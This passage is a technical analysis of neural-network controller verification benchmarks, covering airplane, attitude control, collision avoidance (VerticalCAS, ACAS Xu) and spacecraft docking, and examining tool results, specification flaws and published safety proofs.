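| NNV | Not verified | Not verified | Not verified | – |
| JuliaReach (small initial set only) | 14 s | 11 s | 10 s | 9.5 s |

POLAR, which took part only in 2022, was the fastest tool to verify the quadrotor that year, though it ran on a different computer from CORA. It approximates both the plant and the network with Taylor models, so it doesn't need to convert between two kinds of set. For the quadrotor, it used polynomials of degree four and advanced the plant in steps of 0.005 seconds, or 20 per control period, while one step per control period was enough for Attitude Control.

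CORA became more than ten times faster between 2023 and 2026 on the same hardware. Most of the later gain probably came in 2025, because Sasaki and colleagues describe CORA's 2026 times as broadly comparable to 2025's. However, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues mention only slight improvements in summarizing the 2025 edition, which would understate a drop from 215 seconds to about 33.

Some of this progress may be specific to the benchmark. CORA's developers tuned its parameters for every benchmark in 2026, and by then they had worked with this one for four years. In 2024, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed comparing tools on unseen problems, without letting developers adjust their tools. Such a test would show how much of the speed carries over to a new controller, but the 2026 edition reused the same 12 benchmarks.

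GoTube's time of 7.9 seconds is for a statistical result, not a proof. JuliaReach proved the same thing about the quadrotor in 2024 and 2026, for the small initial set, but the 2024 results list it as verified and the 2026 results list it as unknown.

### Why the airplane controller fails

The airplane starts at the origin without rotating. Its three velocity components and three angles (roll, pitch and yaw) can each start at any value from 0 to 1, with the angles in radians. For the next two seconds, its sideways position and all three angles must stay between −1 and 1.

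The model sets gravity to 1, so its seconds are nominal. If its lengths are in metres, each time unit is about 0.32 real seconds under Earth's gravity, and the whole test lasts 0.64 seconds.

Suppose all six uncertain variables start at their highest value, 1. The model converts the aircraft's velocity from its own axes to the ground's by turning it through roll, pitch and yaw in that order. With cos 1 ≈ 0.540 and sin 1 ≈ 0.841, the steps are:

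1. After roll, the velocity is (1, −0.301, 1.382).
2. After pitch, it is (1.703, −0.301, −0.095).
3. After yaw, the sideways component is 0.841 · 1.703 − 0.540 · 0.301 ≈ 1.27.

At this speed, a coasting aircraft would reach the limit of 1 after about 0.79 seconds. In JuliaReach's run from this start, the aircraft crosses the limit within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. That requires an average speed of at least 1.43, so the aircraft gains sideways speed. The model has no wind and its gravity acts only vertically, so the extra speed must come from forces that the network commands.

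The aircraft can drift sideways faster from another start than from this corner. With no roll, a pitch of 0.79 radians and a yaw of 0.96, the whole velocity points sideways, at a speed of √3 ≈ 1.73, and a coasting aircraft would cross the limit after 0.58 seconds. The average sideways speed over the initial set is about 0.49, which would carry a coasting aircraft 0.98 in two seconds. So for roughly half of all starts, the controller has to brake to keep the aircraft within the limit.

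The angles are a separate problem because their initial range extends to the limit itself. If pitch starts at exactly 1, any command that raises it breaks the specification at once. In the 2022 and 2023 editions, JuliaReach's developers found that pitch exceeded the limit immediately from the highest corner. To get a less trivial result, they ignored this violation and reported the sideways one. In 2024, GoTube's developers stopped after the first time step because their computed set was already outside the limits.

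The pitch violation may be tiny. The aircraft starts without rotating, so a constant pitch acceleration of 1 would change the pitch by only

½ · 1 · 0.1² = 0.005 radians

in the first control period, or about 0.3 degrees. An engineer would probably treat such an overshoot as harmless, whereas a sideways drift that speeds up is a clearer failure.

### Is the network or the specification at fault?

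A specification can be so strict that no controller could meet it, and refuting it would then reveal nothing about the network. The airplane's specification is not of this kind. Since the aircraft starts without rotating, a controller that commanded no moments at all would leave all three angles exactly where they began, within the limits. To control the drift, it could push against the sideways motion with a force equal to twice the sideways speed. Even from the worst start, this would stop the aircraft after a distance of about

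1.73 / 2 ≈ 0.87

which is less than 1. (The 0.1-second control period changes this figure slightly, but not enough to break the limit.) A rule that fits in one sentence therefore meets a specification that a network with 220 hidden neurons does not.

The rule works only because the model lets the controller command any force in any direction, regardless of the aircraft's orientation and airspeed, and the published equations include no maximum. A real airplane gets most of its sideways force by banking, which takes time and changes the other forces on it, so neither the simple rule nor the network would transfer to one.

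So the refutation shows that the network fails this specification, but it is less clear whether the training went wrong. If the expert controller that the network imitates was designed for another goal, such as a particular speed or heading, an accurate copy could still drift too far sideways. Running the expert from the same corner would help to separate the two explanations. If the expert stayed within the limits, the copying would be at fault.

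The refutation also does not show whether the controller is safe from a smaller initial set, for example with all six variables between 0 and 0.1. The 2026 results include no proof for a smaller set, although JuliaReach's developers offer one for the quadrotor. A map of safe and unsafe initial states would be more useful to someone who wanted to use the controller than another failure from the same corner.

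The organisers relaxed the specification once, in 2024, when they widened the sideways limit from 0.5 to 1. A coasting aircraft starting from the highest corner would have crossed the old limit in 0.39 seconds. All five tools still falsified the instance in 2024. The airplane's initial set still included angles up to their limit, so the wider sideways limit could not remove the immediate pitch violation. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe that year's changes to existing benchmarks as making them more challenging. Loosening a limit can do this because proving a specification is harder than refuting one. The changes turned the single pendulum from a falsified benchmark into one that tools could verify.

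The computing times are short because the failure is easy to find. In 2022, POLAR refuted the instance in 0.1 seconds by starting from the highest corner. CORA found a violation the same year through ordinary simulation, without the guaranteed error bounds it has included since 2023.

### What the attitude controller has to avoid

Three of the six variables in Attitude Control, ω₁ to ω₃, are the body's rotation rates about its own axes, and the other three describe its orientation as a *Rodrigues vector*. This vector points along the axis about which a single turn would take the body from its reference orientation to its current one, and its length is the tangent of half the angle of that turn. The length is about 1.30 at the start, so the body starts about 105 degrees from its reference orientation. The network commands three torques.

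The initial set is very small. Each rotation rate is known to within 0.01, and a change of 0.01 in one orientation variable turns the body by less than a degree. For three seconds, the state must stay out of a box in which ω₁ is between −0.2 and 0, ω₂ between −0.5 and −0.4, and ω₃ between 0 and 0.2, with similar ranges for the three orientation variables. The state is in the box only if all six variables are in their ranges at once, so a tool can rule out a violation by showing that, at each moment, at least one variable is outside its range.

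Sasaki and colleagues add that the aim is to show that this specification "does not hold". The same sentence has been in the reports since 2022, but it is probably a mistake, perhaps for a statement that the system does not reach the unsafe set. Taken literally, it means that the controller should enter the forbidden box, but CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that it stays out, as POLAR did in 2022.

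### Would the body avoid the box without a controller?

With all three torques at zero, the equations for two of the rotation rates become

dω₁/dt = 0.25 ω₂ω₃

dω₃/dt = 2 ω₁ω₂

From these it follows that the quantity 8ω₁² − ω₃² never changes, because its rate of change is

16ω₁ · 0.25 ω₂ω₃ − 2ω₃ · 2 ω₁ω₂ = 0

This quantity is at least 8 · 0.44² − 0.66² ≈ 1.11 everywhere in the initial set. Since ω₃² cannot be negative, ω₁² is always at least 1.11/8 ≈ 0.139, so |ω₁| is always at least 0.37. Every point in the forbidden box has |ω₁| of 0.2 or less, so the uncontrolled body never enters the box, either within three seconds or later.

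A proof that the network also avoids the box is still a valid test of the tools, because they have to account for how the network's torques change the motion. But it is not evidence that the network can control attitude. A more informative specification would require the body to slow its rotation and reach a target orientation within a given time, much as the quadrotor must reach a target altitude.

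The printed equations for the orientation also seem to contain an error. If the body has turned about its first axis, so that the Rodrigues vector is (a, 0, 0), and keeps rotating about that axis at a rate ω₁, the second component should stay at zero because the axis does not change. But the benchmark's equation gives that component a rate of change of 0.5 ω₁a². The error appears to come from using the sum of the three squared components where products of two components belong. If the shared code contains the same equations, the tools' proofs apply to a system that does not rotate quite like a real rigid body. The argument about the uncontrolled body is unaffected, since it uses only the rotation rates.

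### Do the tools agree about the attitude controller?

Since 2022, the tools that model sample-and-hold have agreed on the result, except for NNV, which never produced a proof. Run times have always been short, ranging in 2022 from 1.6 seconds for CORA to 10.5 for POLAR. JuliaReach slowed from about 1 second in 2023 to 4.5 in 2024 and 7.2 in 2026 on the same server, although a 2026 software update made it faster on several other benchmarks.

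The exception is immrax, which uses continuous feedback. The 2026 report lists its Attitude Control result as falsified in the table but verified in the text. The summary of the 2025 edition supports the table, since it mentions a disagreement between immrax and the other tools on this benchmark. The text also has some support, because immrax's developers describe a specific run that breaks the specification for the single pendulum but none for Attitude Control.

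The odd sentence about the benchmark's aim may explain this. If immrax's developers read the specification as a claim that the body reaches the box, proving that it stays out would count as falsifying the claim, and the table and the text would describe the same result. A real disagreement is also possible, because the network's torques differ slightly when they change continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. Publishing the starting state of a violating run, if there is one, would settle the matter.

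### Why the attitude problem is easier to verify than the quadrotor

Attitude Control and Quadrotor have the same control period, and their networks have the same hidden layers and activation function. CROWN-Reach still took about a thousand times as long on the quadrotor, and JuliaReach verified the attitude controller but not the quadrotor, so network size cannot explain the difference.

The quadrotor has twice as many state variables as Attitude Control and runs for 50 control periods instead of 30, but the largest difference is in the initial sets. Both benchmarks start with six uncertain variables. Each range is 0.8 wide for the quadrotor and 0.01 wide for Attitude Control, so the quadrotor's initial set has about 260 billion times the volume (80⁶). This difference seems to greatly affect how hard the proof is. When JuliaReach's developers cut the quadrotor's ranges to 0.008, slightly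 narrower than Attitude Control's, the tool finished the proof in about ten seconds, close to the seven it needed for Attitude Control.

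## Are the neural networks for mid-air collision avoidance safe?

Some are safe under restrictive assumptions. Researchers have proved that VerticalCAS, which issues climb and descend advisories to a pilot, prevents near-collisions if the pilot responds promptly and the other aircraft flies level. The networks for ACAS Xu, which issue turn advisories to an unmanned aircraft, are unsafe because they can steer it into a near-collision even with perfect sensors. In the 2026 competition, tools falsified five of the eight VerticalCAS instances they were run on, but in four of those five no controller could have met the specification.

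### How VerticalCAS works

The developers of ACAS X computed a score for each piece of advice in each possible encounter and stored the scores in a large table. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built VerticalCAS as a simplified public counterpart of the version for large manned aircraft. Its table follows the rule

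score of an advisory now = immediate reward + γ · expected best score one second later

where γ is slightly less than 1. The rewards penalise near-collisions most heavily, but they also penalise unnecessary alerts, reversals and strengthened commands. The table therefore accepts a small risk of collision in return for fewer alerts.

The full table takes up 1.22 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics. Julian and Kochenderfer trained VerticalCAS's nine networks, which total 103 kilobytes, to imitate it. Training penalised errors that could change the advice at least 40 times as heavily as errors that could not. The networks' advice still differs from the table's about 5 per cent of the time.

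Each network reads three numbers: the other aircraft's altitude relative to one's own (h), one's own climb rate (v), and the time until the two aircraft are no longer horizontally separated (τ). It gives a score to each of nine advisories, and the system issues the one with the highest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", "do not climb", "do not descend", and six commands to climb or descend at a minimum rate, four of which strengthen an earlier command. If the pilot accelerates upwards at a, the state one second later is

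h ← h − v − a/2

v ← v + a

τ ← τ − 1

Sasaki and colleagues print the last line with a plus sign and give the minimum climb rates in feet per second. The plus sign is probably a slip, because they describe τ as counting down. The unit is probably one too, because a climb at 1,500 feet per second would be supersonic, and Julian and Kochenderfer give the rates in feet per minute.

A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same time.

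### What the pilot may do

After "do not descend" or an ordinary climb command, the competition's pilot may accelerate upwards at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is 32.2 feet per second squared. A strengthened climb command allows only g/3. The corresponding commands for descent allow the same accelerations downwards. After "clear of conflict", the pilot may choose −g/8, 0 or g/8. The pilot stops accelerating once the aircraft complies with a repeated command.

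The pilot can choose among three accelerations each second, so there are up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences of choices over ten seconds. The competition lets tools replace these choices with a single rule. The pilot always picks the middle acceleration under the "middle" rule, and the one that brings the aircraft closest together under the "worst" rule.

A proof under "worst" does not quite cover every pilot, because one who climbs harder reaches different altitudes, where the networks may give different advice. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, developed a method that covers every possible sequence of responses. It translates the network and the possible responses into optimisation problems, solves them in parallel, and stops as soon as it finds a violation. The answer is exact for a fixed number of steps.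 They also proved that without such a limit, no algorithm can settle every question of this kind.

### Which failures could a controller have avoided?

In the competition, one's own aircraft starts between 129 and 133 feet above the other, descending towards it at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. The altitude difference must exceed 100 feet at each of the next ten whole seconds. In 2026, CORA and CROWN-Reach settled all eight instances, each in at most 0.4 seconds. JuliaReach ran only the four "middle" instances and got the same results.

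Most of these verdicts follow from simple arithmetic. With a constant upward acceleration a, the relative altitude after k seconds is

h(k) = h(0) − k · v(0) − k²a/2

Take an aircraft that starts at h = −133 feet, the most favourable end of the range, and descends at 28.5 feet per second. Even if its pilot climbs at g/3, the strongest permitted acceleration, from the first second, after two seconds

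h = −133 + 57 − 21.5 = −97.5 feet

which is inside the forbidden zone. At 25.5 feet per second, a start at −129 feet leads to −99.5 feet. Diving below the other aircraft would not work either, because at about 30 feet per second nobody can cross a 200-foot zone between two checks one second apart.

The table gives the smallest altitude difference at any whole second, for a start at −129 feet and a steady climb from the beginning.

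| Initial descent (ft/s) | Climb at g/3 | Climb at 7g/24 | Climb at g/4 | 2026, "middle" | 2026, "worst" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | 111.5 ft | 108.8 ft | 106.1 ft | Verified | Verified |
| 22.5 | 105.5 ft | 102.8 ft | 97.7 ft | Verified | Falsified |
| 25.5 | 99.5 ft | 94.8 ft | 88.7 ft | Falsified | Falsified |
| 28.5 | 91.8 ft | 85.8 ft | 79.4 ft | Falsified | Falsified |

The four failures at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second are therefore not evidence against the networks. At 25.5 feet per second, a controller could keep the aircraft safe from most starting points, but no controller could do so from those in the top half-foot of the range.

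The system could have avoided the failure at 22.5 feet per second by commanding a climb and strengthening it one second later, which would have kept the altitude difference above 101 feet even with the "worst" pilot. The networks evidently did not do this in time for every start. This is hard to call a mistake, because strengthening a command carries a penalty and was not urgently needed. The aircraft begin 25 seconds away from losing horizontal separation, so when they come within 100 feet vertically they still have more than 20 seconds left. The competition's specification ignores horizontal distance, and none of its five "falsified" verdicts involves an actual near-collision.

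The verified instances do not establish that the aircraft pass each other safely, because the check ends after ten seconds, when the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation. The check is also an easy test of the networks, since by the figures in the table, a device that always output "climb" would receive the same eight verdicts.

### Following the whole encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer had already examined the part of the encounter that the competition leaves out. They divided the altitudes, climb rates and times into 653,600 cells and used ReluVal, a tool that verifies neural networks in isolation, to find every advisory the networks could give within each cell. This took more than 52 million queries but only about five and a half hours of processor time.

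They then started with every cell 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation and computed which cells the aircraft could occupy one second later, then two, and so on. To be conservative, they assumed that any advisory possible in a cell could come from any point in it. They continued the calculation after τ reached zero because the other aircraft might fly alongside at the same speed. After another 29 seconds, the set of reachable cells stopped changing and still contained no near-collision, which proves safety for all later times.

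The result depends on how the pilot responds. In the basic model the pilot accelerates at exactly 12.2 feet per second squared after an ordinary command and 13.4 after a strengthened one, and by no more than 3 in either direction after "clear of conflict". Julian and Kochenderfer then loosened all of these limits by the same amount:

| Loosened by (ft/s²) | Guaranteed altitude difference when τ reaches 0 | Proved safe |
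|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | Yes |
| 3 | 200 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | No |

With the limits loosened by 5, the acceleration in an ordinary climb can be as low as 7.2 feet per second squared, below the competition's g/4 (about 8.05). The proof therefore allows for pilots at least as sluggish as the competition's "worst" one. However, it covers slightly larger networks, with 25 neurons per hidden layer instead of 20, and assumes that the other aircraft stays level.

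Responding late to the system's advice is more dangerous than responding weakly. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the pilot to lag up to three seconds behind the advice, their calculation reached many near-collisions. Suppose the other aircraft is just above and the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still following an earlier command to climb. Once the pilot has climbed past the other aircraft, the system reverses its advice, and the same thing can happen again. Adding a rule that blocks a second reversal removed all the near-collisions. The rule sits outside the networks, so they did not need retraining.

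### How likely is a near-collision?

A yes-or-no analysis treats a one-in-a-billion sequence of pilot errors the same as a common one. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead computes an upper bound on the probability of a near-collision, using similar networks that also take the other aircraft's climb rate as an input.

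Their pilot responds one second late and has a 20 per cent chance each second of accelerating in the wrong direction. After an ordinary climb command, the average response is

0.5 · g/3 + 0.3 · g/2 − 0.2 · g/3 = g/4

which happens to equal the competition's weakest permitted response. The other aircraft accelerates up or down at g/8, or not at all, with equal probability.

For any encounter that starts 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, the probability of a near-collision is at most 6.05 per cent. The bound is highest in a case where both aircraft are descending fast, one's own at about 100 feet per second and the other, about 660 feet below it, at about 78 feet per second. If both start in level flight, the bound is 4.73 per cent.

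These figures apply to the least favourable start in each group, and most flights never have such an encounter, so they are not accident rates. The true probabilities are also lower than the bounds, because the method assumes the worst case within each cell. In a simplified version of the problem, Katz and colleagues first obtained an upper bound of 100 per cent, which is uninformative. They lowered it to 2.68 per cent by splitting the critical cells until there were about 12 million cells in total. The full calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

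Most of the remaining risk probably comes from the assumed pilot behavior, since the original table has nearly the same probabilities under the same assumptions. If so, replacing the table with networks adds little risk, and better networks could not reduce the remaining risk much.

### A proof without reachable sets

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a *control envelope*, a set of rules for which actions are allowed in each state, and a proof that any controller obeying the rules stays safe indefinitely. They then need to show only that the network never picks a forbidden action. This check covers one decision at a time, so they don't have to follow the aircraft through time, and approximation errors cannot build up from step to step. The rules contain polynomials, but most network verifiers accept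 only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues split each verification question into linear pieces and handle the remaining cases exactly.

For VerticalCAS, the analysis proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time. In the others, the networks' advice broke the rules in some regions, and the tool listed all of them. This need not contradict the proof by Julian and Kochenderfer. An envelope check covers every state from which safety is still possible, including states that the aircraft may never reach if it follows the networks' earlier advice. The two analyses may also assume different pilot responses. Engineers can use the complete list to retrain the network in the bad regions or hand control to a simpler rule there.

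### Turning instead of climbing

Julian and Kochenderfer also built HorizontalCAS, which advises weak or strong turns to the left or right. It has 40 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and one of eight values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Turns are harder to analyse than climbs because their equations are nonlinear and position and heading affect each other. Analysing HorizontalCAS with the same method required 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time.

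The proof that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart holds only if both follow the assumed turn rates exactly. Loosening this assumption even slightly broke the proof. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts and retrained the networks. The resulting system tolerates deviations of 0.2 degrees per second but alerts more often.

Both speeds are fixed, at 200 feet per second for one's own aircraft and 185 for the other. When the speeds were equal, the proof failed because the approximations let the other aircraft gain ground it could not really gain. The proof also failed with position errors of up to 5 per cent of the distance, and the calculation took about a hundred times as long. In many cells the networks could advise a strong left or a strong right turn, so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals.

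### Collisions with the ACAS Xu networks

The 45 ACAS Xu networks compress the lookup table of an early collision avoidance prototype for unmanned aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Researchers have used them for years to test verification tools on single decisions, such as whether a network commands a turn when another aircraft approaches from directly ahead.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop over the full range of speeds. Their assumptions favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft turns immediately as advised, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed.

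They worked backwards from near-collisions, dividing all near-collision states into about 1.27 million pieces. For each piece, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the networks would have issued the turn that leads there. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, which meant the piece was unreachable, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is inactive. In the second case, they had found a complete path from a normal start to a near-collision.

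To make this feasible, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. That leaves a finite number of inputs, so the program can run the networks on each one instead of bounding their outputs. The search found near-collisions within a minute, and when they replayed these without rounding, the aircraft still came too close.

In one of these encounters, the aircraft is already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it, and the system turns it back into that path. In another, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the angle to the other aircraft passes from −180 to 180 degrees, so the network receives two very different numbers for the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

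Unlike the four VerticalCAS cases, these failures do not generally come from a lack of time. Even when the slowest permitted aircraft (100 feet per second) flies head-on toward the fastest (1,200 feet per second), the system becomes active about 47 seconds before they meet. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the slower aircraft 500 feet sideways in about 14 seconds.

Random testing would rarely reveal the problem. For aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced 17 near-collisions on average, or about one in 88,000. When one aircraft was climbing or descending relative to the other, the average was 0.07. In 150 million simulations at equal altitude, near-collisions occurred only when the other aircraft was flying faster than 927 feet per second, but the backward search found a near-collision at 390 feet per second.

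### Why ten safe scenarios do not settle the matter

In 2023, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues reported in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* that the ACAS Xu networks were safe in all ten encounters they examined. The aircraft in these encounters are always at the same altitude, so only five of the 45 networks are used. In each encounter, the starting position varies by 5,000 feet to either side and 200 feet forwards or backwards, while both speeds and headings are fixed. The networks give new advice every two seconds instead of every second. One of the ten encounters is a chase from behind. Bak and Tran, who also co-authored this paper, found a near-collision in the same type of encounter but from a different start, so the two results are compatible.

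NNV and nnenum both verified all ten encounters, but NNV took an average of about 39 hours per encounter and nnenum took 172 seconds. Much of nnenum's speed advantage comes from splitting the initial set only when necessary and approximating the aircraft's motion with linear equations fitted to simulations. In the chase from behind, the two tools' simulations from the same starting points ended an average of 243 feet apart sideways, probably because small numerical differences led the networks to give different advice. Both paths were safe, but with this sensitivity, a proof about one implementation may not hold exactly for another.

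These studies also use a very simple model of the aircraft, in which it flies at constant speed and changes its turn rate instantly. *ACAS Xu Benchmarks* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) provides simulation code that can replace this model with F-16 dynamics, so researchers can test whether the networks' advice still works when a turn takes time to develop.

Bak and Tran did prove that the system with rounded inputs is safe under a narrower range of conditions, in which one's own aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and required 3.7 million cases. It does not apply to the original networks, and it covers collisions only at one-second intervals. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,200 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone within one of those intervals. Engineers could remove the first limitation by installing the rounding step on the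 aircraft, so that the system in flight is the one analyzed in the proof, but this would usually make its advice slightly less precise.

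## Why is the spacecraft docking controller still unproved?

As of 2026, nobody has proved that the docking controller keeps the spacecraft within its speed limit from every permitted start. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the limit being a nonlinear function of speed and position. That is probably only a small part of the explanation. The fastest permitted starts are already within 2 per cent of the limit, which leaves little room for approximation error, and the set that CORA computes becomes too large to be useful whatever the limit is.

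### The docking task

Ravaioli, Cunningham and colleagues published the task in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems* (2022). A *deputy* spacecraft must approach a passive *chief*, which stays at the origin. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) lists a planar version, a three-dimensional version, and a version with a satellite whose thrusters cannot push in every direction. The competition uses the planar version.

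Let x be the deputy's position relative to the chief in the direction away from the Earth, and y its position along the orbit. The Clohessy-Wiltshire equations are

d²x/dt² = 3n²x + 2n · dy/dt + Fx/m

d²y/dt² = −2n · dx/dt + Fy/m

Here Fx and Fy are the thrust forces, m is the deputy's mass of 12 kilograms, and n is the chief's orbital rate of 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit in about 102 minutes. From the benchmark's starting states, the terms containing n produce an acceleration of at most about 0.001 metres per second squared, while a thrust of one newton produces 0.083. Over 40 seconds, the deputy therefore moves almost as if its thrusters were the only source of acceleration.

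The specification is

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n · distance

in metres and seconds. It allows 0.2 metres per second at the chief and about 0.41 at a distance of 100 metres, so the deputy has to slow down as it approaches. According to *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024), the numbers relate to the elliptical paths that a spacecraft follows without thrust. One such path is x = A sin(nt), y = 2A cos(nt), which circles the chief once per orbit. The ratio of speed to distance on this path varies between n/2 and 2n, so a deputy coasting around the chief in this way never breaks the limit.

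At the start, x and y each lie between 70 and 106 metres, and each velocity component lies between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second. The limit must hold for 40 seconds. Even at the highest permitted speed, the deputy would need more than five and a half minutes to reach the chief, so a proof would cover only the beginning of the approach.

The network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons with hyperbolic tangent activations, and it issues a new thrust command every second. Reinforcement learning discourages speeding but does not rule it out. In the version of the task that *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* describes, the reward function deducts a hundredth of a point for every metre per second above the speed limit at each time step. A network trained with this penalty could learn to speed briefly if that helped it dock sooner.

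### What the tools have managed so far

| Edition | CORA, full initial set | JuliaReach, largest set reported as proved | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Unknown, 74 s | Positions 87 to 89 m, speeds up to 0.01 m/s per axis, 0.5 s | NNV: not verified |
| 2024 | Unknown | All positions, speeds up to 0.14 m/s per axis, 4.0 s | NNV: unknown; GoTube: half the radius, at 90 per cent confidence, 54 s |
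| 2026 | Unknown, 95 s | All positions, speeds up to 0.14 m/s per axis, 7.5 s | CROWN-Reach and immrax: no result listed |

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) report that CORA stopped without a proof after 100 seconds in 2025. CROWN-Reach and immrax again had no listed result. Sasaki and colleagues write that the benchmark remains unsolved "one more year", which suggests that no tool had proved it in 2022 either.

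JuliaReach now handles a set with a quarter of the volume of the full initial set, up from about 1/250,000 in 2023. The tool probably didn't need more precision to cover the larger set, since its developers switched to a much looser error tolerance and simpler polynomials between 2023 and 2024. They may simply not have tried a larger set before.

In 2024, GoTube computed a statistical enclosure for the full set, but it could check the speed limit only on a set with half the radius. A missing result from CROWN-Reach or immrax is harder to interpret, because the tool may never have been tried on this problem. The file format may have been an obstacle, since Manzanas Lopez and colleagues mentioned in the 2023 edition that some programs could not read the transformations built into the docking network's input and output.

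### How close the fastest starts are to the limit

The limit is lowest where the deputy starts nearest to the chief, at x = y = 70. The distance there is 70√2 ≈ 99.0 metres, so

limit = 0.2 + 0.002054 · 99.0 ≈ 0.4033 metres per second

fastest start = 0.28 · √2 ≈ 0.3960 metres per second

The margin is about 0.007 metres per second. In JuliaReach's reduced set, the fastest starting speed is 0.198 metres per second, which leaves a margin of 0.205, 28 times as large.

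If the deputy starts in this corner and heads straight for the chief, the speed limit falls by about 0.0008 metres per second every second. Gravity slows the deputy a little, but with its thrusters off it would still break the limit after about 11 seconds. The controller therefore has to brake, but only gently. A thrust of about 0.01 newtons against the direction of motion would be enough, so a controller can meet the specification from this corner.

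Elsewhere the deputy can easily stay within the limit. By the same equations, a deputy with its thrusters off would exceed it within 40 seconds from only about one in 100,000 starting states. For nearly all starts, a proof would therefore mainly show that the network does not speed the deputy up too much. It could do so, because training also rewards the network for bringing the deputy closer to the chief.

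CORA and JuliaReach's developers report that simulations look safe, but a few hundred random starts would almost certainly miss the dangerous corner. A single simulation from x = y = 70, with both velocities at −0.28, would be more informative. If it broke the limit, it would falsify the instance. Otherwise, the smallest margin along the trajectory would show how precise a proof has to be.

The network's training may also have included few such starts. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* starts its training runs at speeds of up to 80 per cent of the limit, whereas the competition's starts go up to 98 per cent. It is unclear whether the competition's network was trained with a similar cap.

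### Is the nonlinear speed limit to blame?

Sasaki and colleagues point out that docking is the only benchmark in the competition with a nonlinear specification. This may matter for a tool that accepts only linear conditions, because its user cannot enter the requirement. For the other tools, checking the speed limit takes little work. The script in JuliaReach's *Spacecraft Docking* puts a box around each piece of the computed set and compares the highest speed in the box with the lowest limit in it. In the run published with the script, computing the set took 1.92 seconds and checking the limit took 0.02 seconds.

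The box comparison is crude, though, because a box doesn't record which speeds go with which positions. Across the initial positions, the speed limit ranges from 0.403 to 0.508 metres per second. A controller might sensibly let a distant deputy fly at 0.45, but the check fails if the same box also contains positions near the closest corner, where the limit is lower. Interval arithmetic loses the link between state and command in a similar way.

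A user could avoid this by replacing the limit with four linear conditions that are slightly stricter:

|dx/dt| ≤ 0.1414 + n(x + y)

|dy/dt| ≤ 0.1414 + n(x + y)

Each absolute value stands for two linear conditions. If both velocity components satisfy these conditions, the total speed is at most √2 times the right-hand side. That product is 0.2 + 2n · (x + y)/√2. Since (x + y)/√2 is never greater than the distance, the original limit holds too. At the corner of the initial set where the conditions are strictest, they allow 0.2852 metres per second per axis. No initial velocity component exceeds 0.28, so the whole initial set satisfies the conditions.

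These stricter conditions are tighter than necessary for a deputy moving along one axis, limiting it to 0.285 in that corner instead of 0.403. If the network flies that way, a user could use eight suitably oriented conditions on the velocity, which would allow at least 92 per cent of the full speed in every direction. A user can therefore largely remove the problem of nonlinearity, but nobody knows whether the network satisfies the stricter conditions for all 40 seconds.

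CORA's failure is stronger evidence against the official explanation. Its developers report that the reachable set "explodes over time". They had to plot x on an axis from −50 to 200 metres, even though a deputy that kept to the speed limit could move only about 21 metres in 40 seconds. CORA computes this set without using the specification, so rewording the speed limit would not shrink it.

### Why four variables can be harder than twelve

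CORA proved the quadrotor instance, which has 12 state variables and a nonlinear plant, in 33 seconds. The docking plant has only four state variables and is linear, so its motion under constant thrust has an exact solution. Most of the error must therefore come from bounding the network and carrying those bounds through 40 control periods.

The docking controller is larger than the quadrotor's, although Sasaki and colleagues place it on the simpler side. It has 512 hidden neurons and about 67,000 weights, while the quadrotor's has 192 neurons and 9,000 weights. The docking controller's inputs also cover a wide range, which makes the approximation of each activation function less accurate.

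The precision required is high. If a tool's bound on the thrust is off by e newtons in the same direction throughout, the computed speed is off by

40 · e/12 ≈ 3.3e metres per second

after 40 seconds. To keep this error within the initial margin of 0.007, e must stay below about 0.002 newtons. The true requirement is probably less severe, because the controller should brake and so widen the margin, and a tool that keeps the link between state and command can also take credit for feedback. But if the tool loses that link, the errors add up in much this way.

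The two specifications also apply at different times. The quadrotor must be inside its altitude band by the end of the run, when feedback has had time to shrink the differences between starting states. The docking limit applies from the first instant, when the set of states is still wide and the margin is smallest. The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty because it doesn't reflect these differences.

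JuliaReach succeeded when the speeds were halved, but this doesn't show which of the two main explanations is right, because halving the speeds both widens the margin and narrows the network's inputs. A better experiment would keep the full range of speeds but start the deputy farther away, with x and y between 90 and 106, which would raise the initial margin from 0.007 to 0.065. If the tools still failed, the network would be the main obstacle.

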